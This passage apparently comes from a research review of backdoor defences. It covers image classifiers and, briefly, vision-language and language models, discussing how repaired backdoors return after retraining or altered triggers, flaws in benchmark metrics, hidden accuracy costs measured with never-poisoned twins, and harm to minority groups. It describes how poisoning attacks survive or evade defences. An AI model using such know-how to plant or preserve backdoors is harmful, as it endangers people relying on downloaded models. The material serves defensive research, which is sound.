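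Purification failed more clearly against a recent clean-label backdoor. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested DataElixir, a diffusion-based purifier. It reduced attack success from 98% to 78% on a dataset based on CIFAR-10, from 72% to 51% on one based on ImageNet, and from 98% to 82% on one of face photographs. Reconstructing an image can evidently preserve a trigger along with the visible content.

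## When a defence counts as having worked

Most of the results so far are attack success rates measured after a defence was applied. A low rate shows that the tested trigger no longer works on the tested model. Separate tests are needed to show that the model no longer contains the backdoor, or that the defence would also work against other attacks, datasets and networks.

### Low attack success on the tested trigger

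One run is not enough to show that a defence works, even in a single setting. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times in the same setting, with the BadNets patch on 0.5% of CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable across runs for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

An attacker can also use a trigger that differs from the one in the training data. Wu and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right corner, but not to one at the bottom. Triggers that cover the whole image tended to work better when they were stronger at test time. Testing a defence with only the original trigger can therefore overstate how well it works.

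BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, combines attack success and clean accuracy in a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 100% to 0% but breaks the network, cutting accuracy from 93% to 10%, scores higher, at (1 − 0.83 + 1)/2 = 0.585. The score is therefore useful only alongside the two measures it combines.

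### Backdoors that return after further training

If a repaired network can relearn its backdoor from a handful of examples in a few epochs, some of the old backdoor has probably survived, because a network that never had one should not be able to learn it from so little training. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested five repair methods this way, including adversarial neuron pruning and FT-SAM, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*.

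In one experiment, researchers trained each repaired network for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The triggered images numbered less than 1% of the original poisoned images, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Attack success had been low after every repair, but it rose quickly with this training. The average recovery was about 82% for adversarial neuron pruning and 85% for FST, a fine-tuning method that resets the network's last layer.

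Attack success stayed low in two control groups: networks that had never been poisoned, and backdoored networks that Min and colleagues had fine-tuned on images with the true trigger and correct labels. In one CIFAR-10 setting, attack success in the second group was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the further training. A thorough repair is therefore possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger.

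To find out why the other repairs were less durable, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The test mixes the weights of the repaired network with those of the backdoored one. With ordinary repairs, attack success was already above 20% in some mixtures where the backdoored network's share was just over half. With the true-trigger repair, it stayed at 2% or less until that share passed 80%. Ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as the trigger fails, while the weights are still close to a state in which it works.

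Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the weights further away. It first reconstructs an approximate trigger, and then repeats three steps:

1. Move a short distance ρ from the current weights W back towards the backdoored ones, to W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.
2. At that point, compute the gradient that would make the network classify clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger correctly.
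3. Apply this gradient to the current weights W.

The backdoor is stronger at the point in step 1, so the gradient there still acts against it after the repaired network has stopped responding to the trigger. After further training, average attack success on CIFAR-10 was between 3.7% and 5.0%, depending on the network and poisoning rate. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 7.5%, and the repair had lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 68.2%.

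In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retraining test on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, including several whose features overlap with those of ordinary images. The table shows averages. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger, SAU trains the network on images altered to make it misclassify them, and BI-BAU is the paper's own method.

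| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success after repair | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| True trigger, correct labels | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

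PAM did much worse in this test than in the original paper, only partly because the attacks were harder. Against BadNets, attack success after further training was 58% here and 4% in a comparable test by Min and colleagues. Min and colleagues chose ρ separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10, although they found that the exact value mattered little above 0.3. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way.

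Even the repair that used the true trigger did not always last. Against Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, attack success rose from 3% to 71% after further training. This could mean that part of the backdoor had survived, or that networks learn this trigger very easily. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report that clean networks did not readily learn the backdoor from the retraining, which favours the first explanation. A fair test needs this control for every attack, because some triggers are easier to learn than others.

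BI-BAU searches for altered images that set off the backdoor but keep their ordinary content, and trains the network to classify them correctly. It also penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images. The training is meant to counteract what the network learned from the poison without interfering with its normal task.

Removing a backdoor without losing clean accuracy becomes difficult when the features of triggered images resemble those of the target class. Zhu, Wei and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks that create this overlap. The defence BI-BAU kept attack success at 8% after further training, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points.

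Two recent papers found the same weakness in other kinds of model. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), attacks on models repaired by pruning regained a high success rate after the models were trained on as few as 50 poisoned examples. Models repaired with the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights, resisted longer. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a repair of this general kind on a small add-on to a language model. Attack success rose from 0% to 100% after one epoch on five poisoned examples, but stayed at 0% in the never-poisoned controls.

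These results matter most to someone who plans to train a repaired model further on data that may not be clean. Developers often adapt downloaded models this way, and a few leftover triggered images could restore the backdoor.

### Backdoors that respond to an altered trigger

A dormant backdoor might also respond to a slightly different trigger, without any change to the model. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested this on six repair methods and seven attacks. On CIFAR-10, average attack success with the original trigger was between 2% and 57%, depending on the repair. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the trigger raised it to between 85% and 98%.

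However, small designed changes can also fool networks that have no backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore applied the same method to networks that had never been poisoned. The table shows average attack success when the attacker could inspect the network and when they could only submit images and see the scores.

| Network and dataset | Inspection: never poisoned | Inspection: repaired | Queries: never poisoned | Queries: repaired |
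|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the effect does not come from a surviving backdoor, because the attack works almost as well on networks that never had one. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the gaps between the two kinds of network are 31 and 27 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from repairs that failed outright, since one of the six methods left four of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors fully active rather than dormant.

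Min and colleagues also altered the triggered images instead of the network. This raised average attack success on repaired networks by 66 percentage points but had little effect on networks that had never been poisoned. The method was partly designed to produce this contrast, because an earlier version also fooled the never-poisoned network and they then added a penalty for changes that worked on a thoroughly repaired network.

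In tests by Zhu, Liang and Wu, adding random noise to every input worked poorly as a defence against altered triggers. Noise strong enough to lower clean accuracy to between 67% and 70% still left attack success between 57% and 75%.

### Measuring what is left inside the network

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tried to measure a dormant backdoor directly. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares how the neurons most affected by the trigger respond to triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one (A), the repaired one (D) and a clean one (C). If S is the similarity between two networks in one layer, the coefficient is the average over all layers of

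(S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. For example, if the repaired network has a similarity of 0.8 to the backdoored one in some layer, and the clean network has a similarity of 0.4, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.67. The coefficient often remained high after repairs that had reduced attack success almost to zero.

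A defender could not compute the coefficient, since it requires the trigger and a clean network for comparison. It is also unclear how well the coefficient predicts whether a backdoor will return. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that it usually correlated strongly with attack success under an altered trigger, but the later results of Zhu, Wei and colleagues don't show the same pattern for further training. On BadNets, SAU, BTI-DBF and BI-BAU had similar rescaled coefficients (0.17, 0.16 and 0.15), but attack success after further training was 97%, 89% and 4%, respectively. Adversarial neuron pruning had a much higher rescaled coefficient, 0.62, but attack success was also 4%.

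No single test settles whether a backdoor is gone. If further training brings the backdoor back faster than it creates one in a never-poisoned control model, that is good evidence that something survived the defence. If the backdoor does not return quickly, a different test might still bring it back.

### Other attacks, datasets and networks

Papers that propose defences often provide little evidence that the defences work outside the settings in which they were tested. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 such papers, published between 2018 and 2025 and nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training, 33% during it and under 5% before it. Only 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, about 20% use ImageNet-1K (the 1,000-class version of ImageNet), and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run. The five most commonly tested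 attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

The survey is inconsistent about how many papers rely on easy datasets. Its conclusion states that 73% of defences use only MNIST or CIFAR-10, while its introduction states that over 73% use them, possibly alongside others. The introduction's version seems more likely, because most of the papers use three datasets.

Abad and colleagues then ran about 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with five attacks, four types of network and poisoning rates of up to 20%. They ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. The table shows some of the averages, including accuracy with no attack. The first row gives the average for the undefended networks in the paper's appendix. In the columns for poisoned data, each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success. PDB plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, and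 I-BAU trains the network on images altered to fool it.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 20% poison | ImageNet-1K, no attack | ImageNet-1K, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – | 69.4% | – |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 46.5%, 95.3% | 0.1% | 15.5%, 97.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 9.1%, 68.3% | 70.9% | 71.1%, 0.5% |
| Neural attention distillation | 68.3% | 62.1%, 25.0% | 0.1% | 0.1%, 50.0% |
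| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.2%, 26.2% | 1.2% | 1.7%, 4.4% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 60.5%, 20.7% | Did not finish | Did not finish |

Abad and colleagues say that spectral signatures often preserve accuracy without stopping the attack. On CIFAR-100 with 20% poison, the filter neither stopped the attack nor preserved accuracy. With no attack, accuracy under the filter was already about 11 points below the undefended baseline, and it fell another 23 points with the poison. The poison itself may have caused some of the second drop, since several attacks also lowered the accuracy of undefended networks.

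The test also violated the filter's main assumption, which is that poisoned images are a minority of their class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and 20% of the training set is 10,000 images. If the attacker labels all of these as one class, over 95% of that class is poisoned. Even a 1% poisoning rate would poison about half of it. The same rate would poison a much smaller share of the class in CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class.

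Meta-Sift was the only defence that combined near-zero attack success with high accuracy on ImageNet-1K, where its accuracy ranged from about 66% to 80% across the four types of network. On CIFAR-100, a smaller and easier dataset, its accuracy averaged about 12% even without an attack, so testing on each dataset alone would lead to opposite conclusions about its value. Meta-Sift was designed to select a small trusted set, not to produce a finished model, so results may depend heavily on how the network is trained afterwards.

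Some of the low and moderate attack success rates come from networks that no longer work. After neural attention distillation on ImageNet-1K, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. An attack success rate of exactly 50.0% probably means half of these networks gave the target class for every image. Other averages for collapsed networks are 42.9% and 57.1%, or three sevenths and four sevenths, which suggests they are averages of as few as seven runs.

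A defence also has to be tested under attack, as anti-backdoor learning shows. With no poison, its accuracy was 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.7% on ImageNet-1K, about the same as the undefended networks. At a poisoning rate of 20%, its accuracy fell to 17.9% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K.

### What default settings can show

The experiments are a good guide to how a defence performs when someone downloads it and runs it unchanged. They don't show how well it could work after careful tuning, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several methods. Wu and colleagues found that pruning methods, including adversarial and Lipschitz pruning, were very sensitive to their settings even on CIFAR-10. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can tune only for clean accuracy, so results after ideal tuning would overstate what that defender could achieve.

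Many ImageNet-1K runs exceeded the limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using over 300 gigabytes of memory. These failures show that a method needs a lot of time or memory, but not that it would have left the backdoor in place. The averages include only finished runs, so two defences may have been averaged over different attacks and networks. This is a likely reason why one detector averaged 82.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with no attack, above the undefended baseline of 79.9%.

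The experiments also cover only images and a small share of the 183 defences. Abad and colleagues chose the ones they tested partly because their code was available and easy to run. The experiments support the conclusion that good results on one dataset often fail to carry over to another, but they are too uneven to rank the defences or to show that whole families of them don't work.

### How BackdoorBench compares

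BackdoorBench covers more combinations under a common procedure. It includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and its main evaluation pairs 12 of the attacks with 16 of the defences on four datasets, four types of network and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving 11,492 results. Its largest dataset is Tiny-ImageNet, which is much easier to run than ImageNet-1K.

BackdoorBench reports more favourable results than Abad and colleagues do. With a ResNet-18 and 5% poison, most defences weakened the backdoor without a large drop in clean accuracy. Different datasets and settings may explain much of the contrast. In both studies, results were worse on harder datasets, and most defences in BackdoorBench scored much lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. Results also depended on the attack in both studies. In BackdoorBench, most defences removed BadNets easily but did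 poorly against Blend, even though both attacks date from 2017.

Studies differ on how the poisoning rate affects defences. Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the rate rises. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern for spectral signatures and several other data-filtering methods, which weaken because more poison gets past the filter. But for fine-pruning, neural attention distillation and other methods based on fine-tuning, they found that attack success first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. This may be because a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning on clean data changes its weights more.

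Anti-backdoor learning also found poisoned images better at a higher poisoning rate in one test. Under a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images it set aside were poisoned when the rate was 5%, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%.

The CIFAR-100 results of Abad and colleagues are closer to this more mixed account than their own summary is. With neural attention distillation, average attack success was 32% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 25% at a rate of 20%. With PDB, the figures were 34% and 21%. A defence that has stopped an attack at a high poisoning rate may therefore still fail at a lower one.

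## What a defence costs in accuracy

Papers usually report a defence's effect on accuracy as the drop in the poisoned model's clean accuracy from before the defence to after it. If fine-tuning takes a backdoored network from 91.65% to 90.64%, the reported drop is 1.01 percentage points. This figure combines any accuracy lost by removing the backdoor with any lost by fine-tuning on a small set of images, which can lower the accuracy of any network, including one that never had a backdoor.

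The measured change in accuracy also depends on how accurate the poisoned model was before the defence was applied. CutMix, for example, raised accuracy by nine points on a network that the poison had already damaged.

### The never-poisoned twin

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a control that isolates the effect a defence has on any model, backdoored or not. They train a twin of the poisoned model with the same recipe and random seed, but replace each poisoned example with its original image and label. They then run the same defence on both models. The twin has no backdoor, so removing one cannot explain any accuracy it loses.

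Abad and colleagues had already run defences on unpoisoned data and recommended doing so, but they did not subtract the resulting accuracy loss from the reported loss. Xu and colleagues also checked the papers that introduced five well-known defences and BackdoorBench, and found that none had measured how much a defence lowers the accuracy of a model that was never poisoned.

BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins were trained on 50,000 images that included ten poisoned ones. Xu and colleagues used only twins on which the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. When they bypassed the restriction and trained some twins without poisoned images, the average accuracy losses changed by at most 0.35 points.

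The four accuracies needed for the comparison are shown below for fine-tuning and the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, averaged over 11 pairs of networks.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.65% | 90.64% | 1.01 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |
| Gap between them | 2.06 | 2.94 | 0.88 |

The reported cost is the twin's loss plus whatever the poisoned model lost beyond that:

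reported cost = twin's loss + extra loss = 0.13 + 0.88 = 1.01

Some papers measure the drop in accuracy relative to a clean model instead of the poisoned one. This adds the accuracy gap between the two models, so the drop for the same fine-tuning becomes 0.13 + 0.88 + 2.06 = 3.07 points.

The next table gives the same breakdown for all eight defences that Xu and colleagues ran on these BadNets models. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger and repairs the network only if it finds one. The averages cover only the runs in which the defence cut attack success to 5% or less. Every method did so in all 11 runs except Neural Cleanse, which did so in eight. A negative cost is a gain in accuracy, and a negative extra loss means the twin lost more accuracy than the poisoned model did.

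| Defence | Reported cost | Twin's loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

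The reported accuracy loss would be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to run one of these defences as a precaution. Fine-pruning seems to improve the poisoned model's accuracy slightly, but it lowers the accuracy of the model's unpoisoned twin by about a point. SAU and I-BAU also reduce the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's.

Anti-backdoor learning did the most damage. It lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in 41 of the 50 twins across seven attacks, including all 11 BadNets twins.

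The figure for adversarial neuron pruning is probably too low. BackdoorBench chooses how much to prune by measuring attack success on test images with the real trigger, which a defender does not have. On a twin, attack success is already below 1% and varies only by chance, so this rule often picks a setting that prunes very little. Xu and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores attack success and prunes as much as possible within a limit on lost accuracy. With that rule, the twin's average accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

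### Why fine-tuning seemed to improve some models

On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, fine-tuning raises the accuracy of models poisoned with WaNet, BPP (which reduces the range of colours in an image) and Input-Aware (which makes a different trigger for each image). Xu and colleagues traced the gains to a setting in the benchmark.

Developers normally lower the learning rate during training so that the network can settle. BackdoorBench trains most of its poisoned models for 100 epochs and lowers the rate gradually. For these three attacks, however, it schedules the drops for epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. Training stops at epoch 100, so the rate never falls. The attacks' original code used the same schedule but trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

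Models trained this way are less accurate, and fine-tuning makes up the difference. In these tests, it brought twins that started about three points apart to within about 0.2 points of each other. A twin's measured loss is therefore roughly its starting accuracy minus a final accuracy set by the defence. The WaNet twin trained this way rose from 91.50% to 93.49%, a gain of 1.99 points, while the one trained on the standard schedule fell from 94.18% to 93.67%, a loss of 0.51 points.

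Xu and colleagues swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets to check that the schedule was responsible. The last column averages the twin's loss over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence | Twin's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls gradually | 94.18% | 0.78 |
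| BadNets | Falls gradually (original setting) | 93.71% | 0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

Correcting one setting turned a 1.84-point accuracy gain on WaNet into a 0.78-point loss, and the reverse change made the same defences appear to improve accuracy on BadNets. In 131 of 132 individual comparisons, the schedule predicted whether the twin lost or gained accuracy.

The effect was larger on CIFAR-100, where fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the undertrained WaNet twin by 4.5 points and made no clear difference to the properly trained one. Xu and colleagues also reproduced the effect in another toolkit, BackdoorBox, by cutting a 200-epoch training run to 100 epochs. Fine-tuning then raised the twin's accuracy by 6.1 points. Pruning without further training lowered accuracy under both schedules, as expected if the gains come from training an unfinished model.

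Fine-tuning an undertrained model does improve it, but the gain has nothing to do with the backdoor, so it is not evidence that a defence removes backdoors with little loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite the benchmark, and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on these models. One, on a method called CGD, reported a 3.4% improvement on WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on matching models that had never been poisoned, accuracy rose by 2.4 points with the original training schedule and fell by 0.4 points with the corrected one.

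### How the benchmark's rating treats a gain

BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate subtracts the fall in clean accuracy from the fall in attack success, adds 1 and halves the result, but it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Suppose a defence cuts attack success from 97% to 1%, a fall of 0.96. If it also lowers accuracy by one point, the rating is (0.96 − 0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.975. If accuracy does not change, the rating is 0.98. On the undertrained WaNet models, the three defences in the schedule test raised accuracy by 3.07 points on average. In this example, a gain of that size would also leave the rating at 0.98. A reader who sees only the rating would miss the rise in accuracy, a hint that something was wrong with the starting model.

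On the leaderboard, the formula replaced a gain with zero in 13 of 15 entries for the three undertrained attacks. It did this in none of the 25 entries for attacks whose models were fully trained and not badly damaged by the poison.

Counting the gain in full would make the problem worse, because it would raise the defence's rating to (0.96 + 0.0307 + 1)/2 = 0.995. Xu and colleagues instead suggest measuring the fall in accuracy relative to a clean model trained with the benchmark's standard recipe. The average fall on WaNet is then 0.59 points with the original schedule and 0.77 with the corrected one, and the ratings in this example are 0.977 and 0.976.

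This change of reference point has little effect on the ranking of defences. All defences against a given attack start from the same poisoned model, so the change shifts their accuracy losses by the same amount. It did not reverse the order of any of the 28 pairs among the eight defences. The reference point matters more when a paper averages over several attacks or states that its method loses no accuracy.

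### Clean data and weak defences

The reported accuracy loss from a repair also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Xu and colleagues tested two repairs, with different amounts of clean data, on ten never-poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, and on ten poisoned counterparts to see whether the repairs worked. The table gives the accuracy the never-poisoned networks lost. The last column shows how often fine-tuning reduced attack success on the poisoned networks to 5% or less.

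| Share of training data available | Loss from fine-pruning | Loss from fine-tuning | Backdoors removed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning uses clean data to repair the damage from pruning, so its accuracy loss falls steadily as the amount of clean data increases. The headline changes in accuracy in the five defence papers that Xu and colleagues checked ranged from a small gain to a loss of 3.6 points. Changing only the amount of clean data produced almost the same range of losses on networks with no backdoor. This amount matters when comparing papers, because Wu and Wang tested adversarial pruning with 1% of the training data, while BackdoorBench gives its defences 5%.

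Fine-tuning on 1% of the data for a fixed number of epochs makes few updates, so it barely changes the network. The network loses little accuracy but keeps the backdoor.

The same problem arises when the defences that reduce accuracy least are used against other attacks. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs with the original schedule. They succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs against Blend, Refool and two attacks that hide the trigger in an image's frequency patterns. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of these models' twins by at most about a quarter of a point, but that small loss means little when Blend still succeeded 88% of the time on average after fine-tuning.

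### The cost when a model may be clean

A company that downloads a model rarely knows whether it has a backdoor. If the probability is p, the expected loss from running a defence is

(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported cost

Benchmarks normally give only the reported drop in accuracy, which is the right figure when p is 1. The table applies the formula to four defences, using the BadNets figures above.

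| Defence | p = 1% | p = 25% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.01 |
| Neural attention distillation | 0.35 | 0.77 | 2.10 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.04 | 0.73 | −0.22 |
| SAU | 2.69 | 2.37 | 1.39 |

Fine-pruning loses the least accuracy of the four defences when the model is known to have this backdoor. Fine-tuning loses less than fine-pruning when the model is probably clean. If p is the probability that the model has the backdoor, their expected losses are equal when 0.13 + 0.88p = 1.05 − 1.27p, which gives p = 0.43.

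Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences whose order reverses in this way, at values of p between 0.24 and 0.77. They ran this analysis after their planned ranking test failed, and no reversal had statistical support on WaNet or Blend. The formula doesn't depend on those results, but a defender would need figures for the attacks that seem likely.

A defence that tests for a backdoor before repairing a model can avoid most of the accuracy loss on clean models if it raises few false alarms. In a separate set of experiments, Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor in all 14 poisoned models and in 4 of their 14 clean twins. Its repair lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by only 0.78 points on average, but lowered the twins' accuracy by 3.40 points when Xu and colleagues forced it to repair all of them. They explain that the method can find a small, real trigger in a poisoned model but has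 to construct a large pattern in a clean one, and training the network to ignore that pattern does damage. With false alarms on 4 of 14 clean models, the expected loss on a clean model is about 4/14 × 3.40 = 0.97 points, more than the loss on a poisoned one.

### Why the price of removal is still unknown

Xu and colleagues advise against treating the extra loss as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the poisoned model also starts from a lower accuracy than its twin. Averaged over the seven defences other than anti-backdoor learning, the poisoned models lost 2.34 points and the twins 1.98, an extra loss of 0.36. But the poisoned models also finished 2.42 points below their twins, and the four accuracies (each model's before and after the defence) don't show how much of that gap comes from removing the backdoor.

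Xu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of lower starting accuracy by testing the defences on clean networks that they had deliberately made less accurate. These had no backdoor, so any extra loss had to come from the lower starting accuracy. Some networks had trained with a few random wrong labels. The defences repaired much of that damage, so these networks lost less accuracy than the twins. Others had trained on less data and lost about as much as the twins or slightly more. Extrapolated to the gap in BackdoorBench, the first result would attribute 64% of the reported accuracy loss to removing the backdoor, and the second would attribute −3%. The share would be 15% if starting accuracy had no effect. Xu and colleagues therefore report the twin's loss as a measured quantity but give no figure for the loss due to removal.

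A mistake in their code also affected their estimates. In an early version, the defender's clean images were the same ones the attacker had poisoned, but with correct labels, which made removal unrealistically easy. After they corrected this, the extra loss in one set of experiments fell from 1.05 points to 0.02, and successful removals fell from 47 of 48 to 37.

The study has other limits. Its image experiments used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with fairly small convolutional networks, and most relied on BackdoorBench. Several predictions that the group recorded in advance failed. They expected the reported accuracy loss on BadNets to rise with the poisoning rate, but it fell for all eight defences between rates of 5% and 20%. They then predicted that it would also fall for Blend and one other attack, but it rose. They could not repeat the schedule test at a poisoning rate of 1% because most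 of the attacks failed to implant a backdoor. The idea that each defence has its own level of accuracy held only partly, and failed for I-BAU and for another type of network.

### Who bears the cost

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for a few people or a rare kind of image. If a group makes up 1% of the test set and accuracy on it falls by 14 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. Researchers who study this problem therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model performs worst.

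*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly EPIC, the defence that drops training examples with isolated gradients, removes examples from minority groups in two datasets. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds, and its smallest group is water birds photographed on land. CelebA contains faces to be classified as blond or not blond, and its smallest group is blond men. In both, EPIC dropped examples from the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison, and far faster than those from the large groups.

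The experiment compared EPIC with a version that kept every minority example, to measure how dropping these examples affected accuracy. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Dataset and attack | Worst group, minority kept | Worst group, ordinary EPIC | All images, minority kept | All images, ordinary EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
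| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 14.3 points lower when EPIC could drop minority examples, while overall accuracy was about the same. The differences on Waterbirds were smaller and much less certain, because there were only three runs and their results varied by several points. Keeping the minority examples did not make any of the attacks noticeably more successful.

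The attacks made the task harder, because two of them put wrongly labelled images in the same class as the smallest group, and gradient matching altered images from that group. In practice, a defender also could not exempt the smallest group, since EPIC has no information about which group an example belongs to.

Poison and rare examples both tend to have a high loss as well as isolated gradients. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues studied two-class problems in which the attacker flips the labels of the images that are easiest for the model to classify. Suppose the model gives those images' true class a probability of 0.95 on average, and gives the true class of minority images 0.40. After the flip, the probability of the easy images' new label is only 0.05, so their loss is higher than that of the minority images. The researchers proved that, under some assumptions about how much the probabilities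 vary, this ordering holds for nearly every pair of one flipped image and one minority image.

The proof implies that methods which help minorities by giving high-loss examples more weight also give the poison more weight, because any cut-off that includes the minority also includes the poison. This is less of a problem for filters. A filter that deletes the highest-loss examples first would remove this kind of poison before it reached the minority, and would harm the minority only if it deleted too much. But a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate has no clear point at which to stop deleting.

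Experiments confirmed the danger of giving these examples more weight. Just Train Twice repeats the examples that a first model got wrong. On CelebA, it selected 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues removed the poison from the repeated examples. They also combined such methods with EPIC, but settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority examples, and looser settings left poison for the reweighting method to amplify.

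Earlier work on fairness found a similar conflict. *FR-Train* (2020) tested several fairness methods on criminal justice and census records after flipping some labels in one group. Sanitising the data first did not always improve accuracy and fairness, and sometimes lowered both. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes looking for abnormal examples separately within each sensitive group of each class. The defender removes a suspicious set from one group at a time, retrains the model and checks it on clean validation data. This avoids treating a group as suspicious merely because it differs from the majority, but the defender has to know which group each example belongs to.

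Other defences may distribute accuracy losses differently. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect methods that look for easily learned poison to spare minorities, though these methods may miss poison that the model learns slowly. They expect filters that compare the data with a trusted set to delete minority examples whenever the trusted set contains too few of them. They did not test either prediction. Filters that remove a fixed number of images per class also put rare classes at risk, because deleting 375 images removes 7.5% of a class of 5,000 but 75% of a class of 500.

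Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not test noisy gradients or pruning either, although they cite earlier work on a conflict between privacy and fairness. There is reason to suspect that both defences reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Clipping shortens the longest gradients, and rare examples that the model still gets wrong are likely to have long gradients. A neuron that responds only to a small group is idle on most clean images, as a backdoor neuron is, so fine-pruning could delete it with little effect on overall accuracy, which the defender uses to decide when to stop pruning.

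## Whether the defences carry over to language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes. A language model instead continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training lowers

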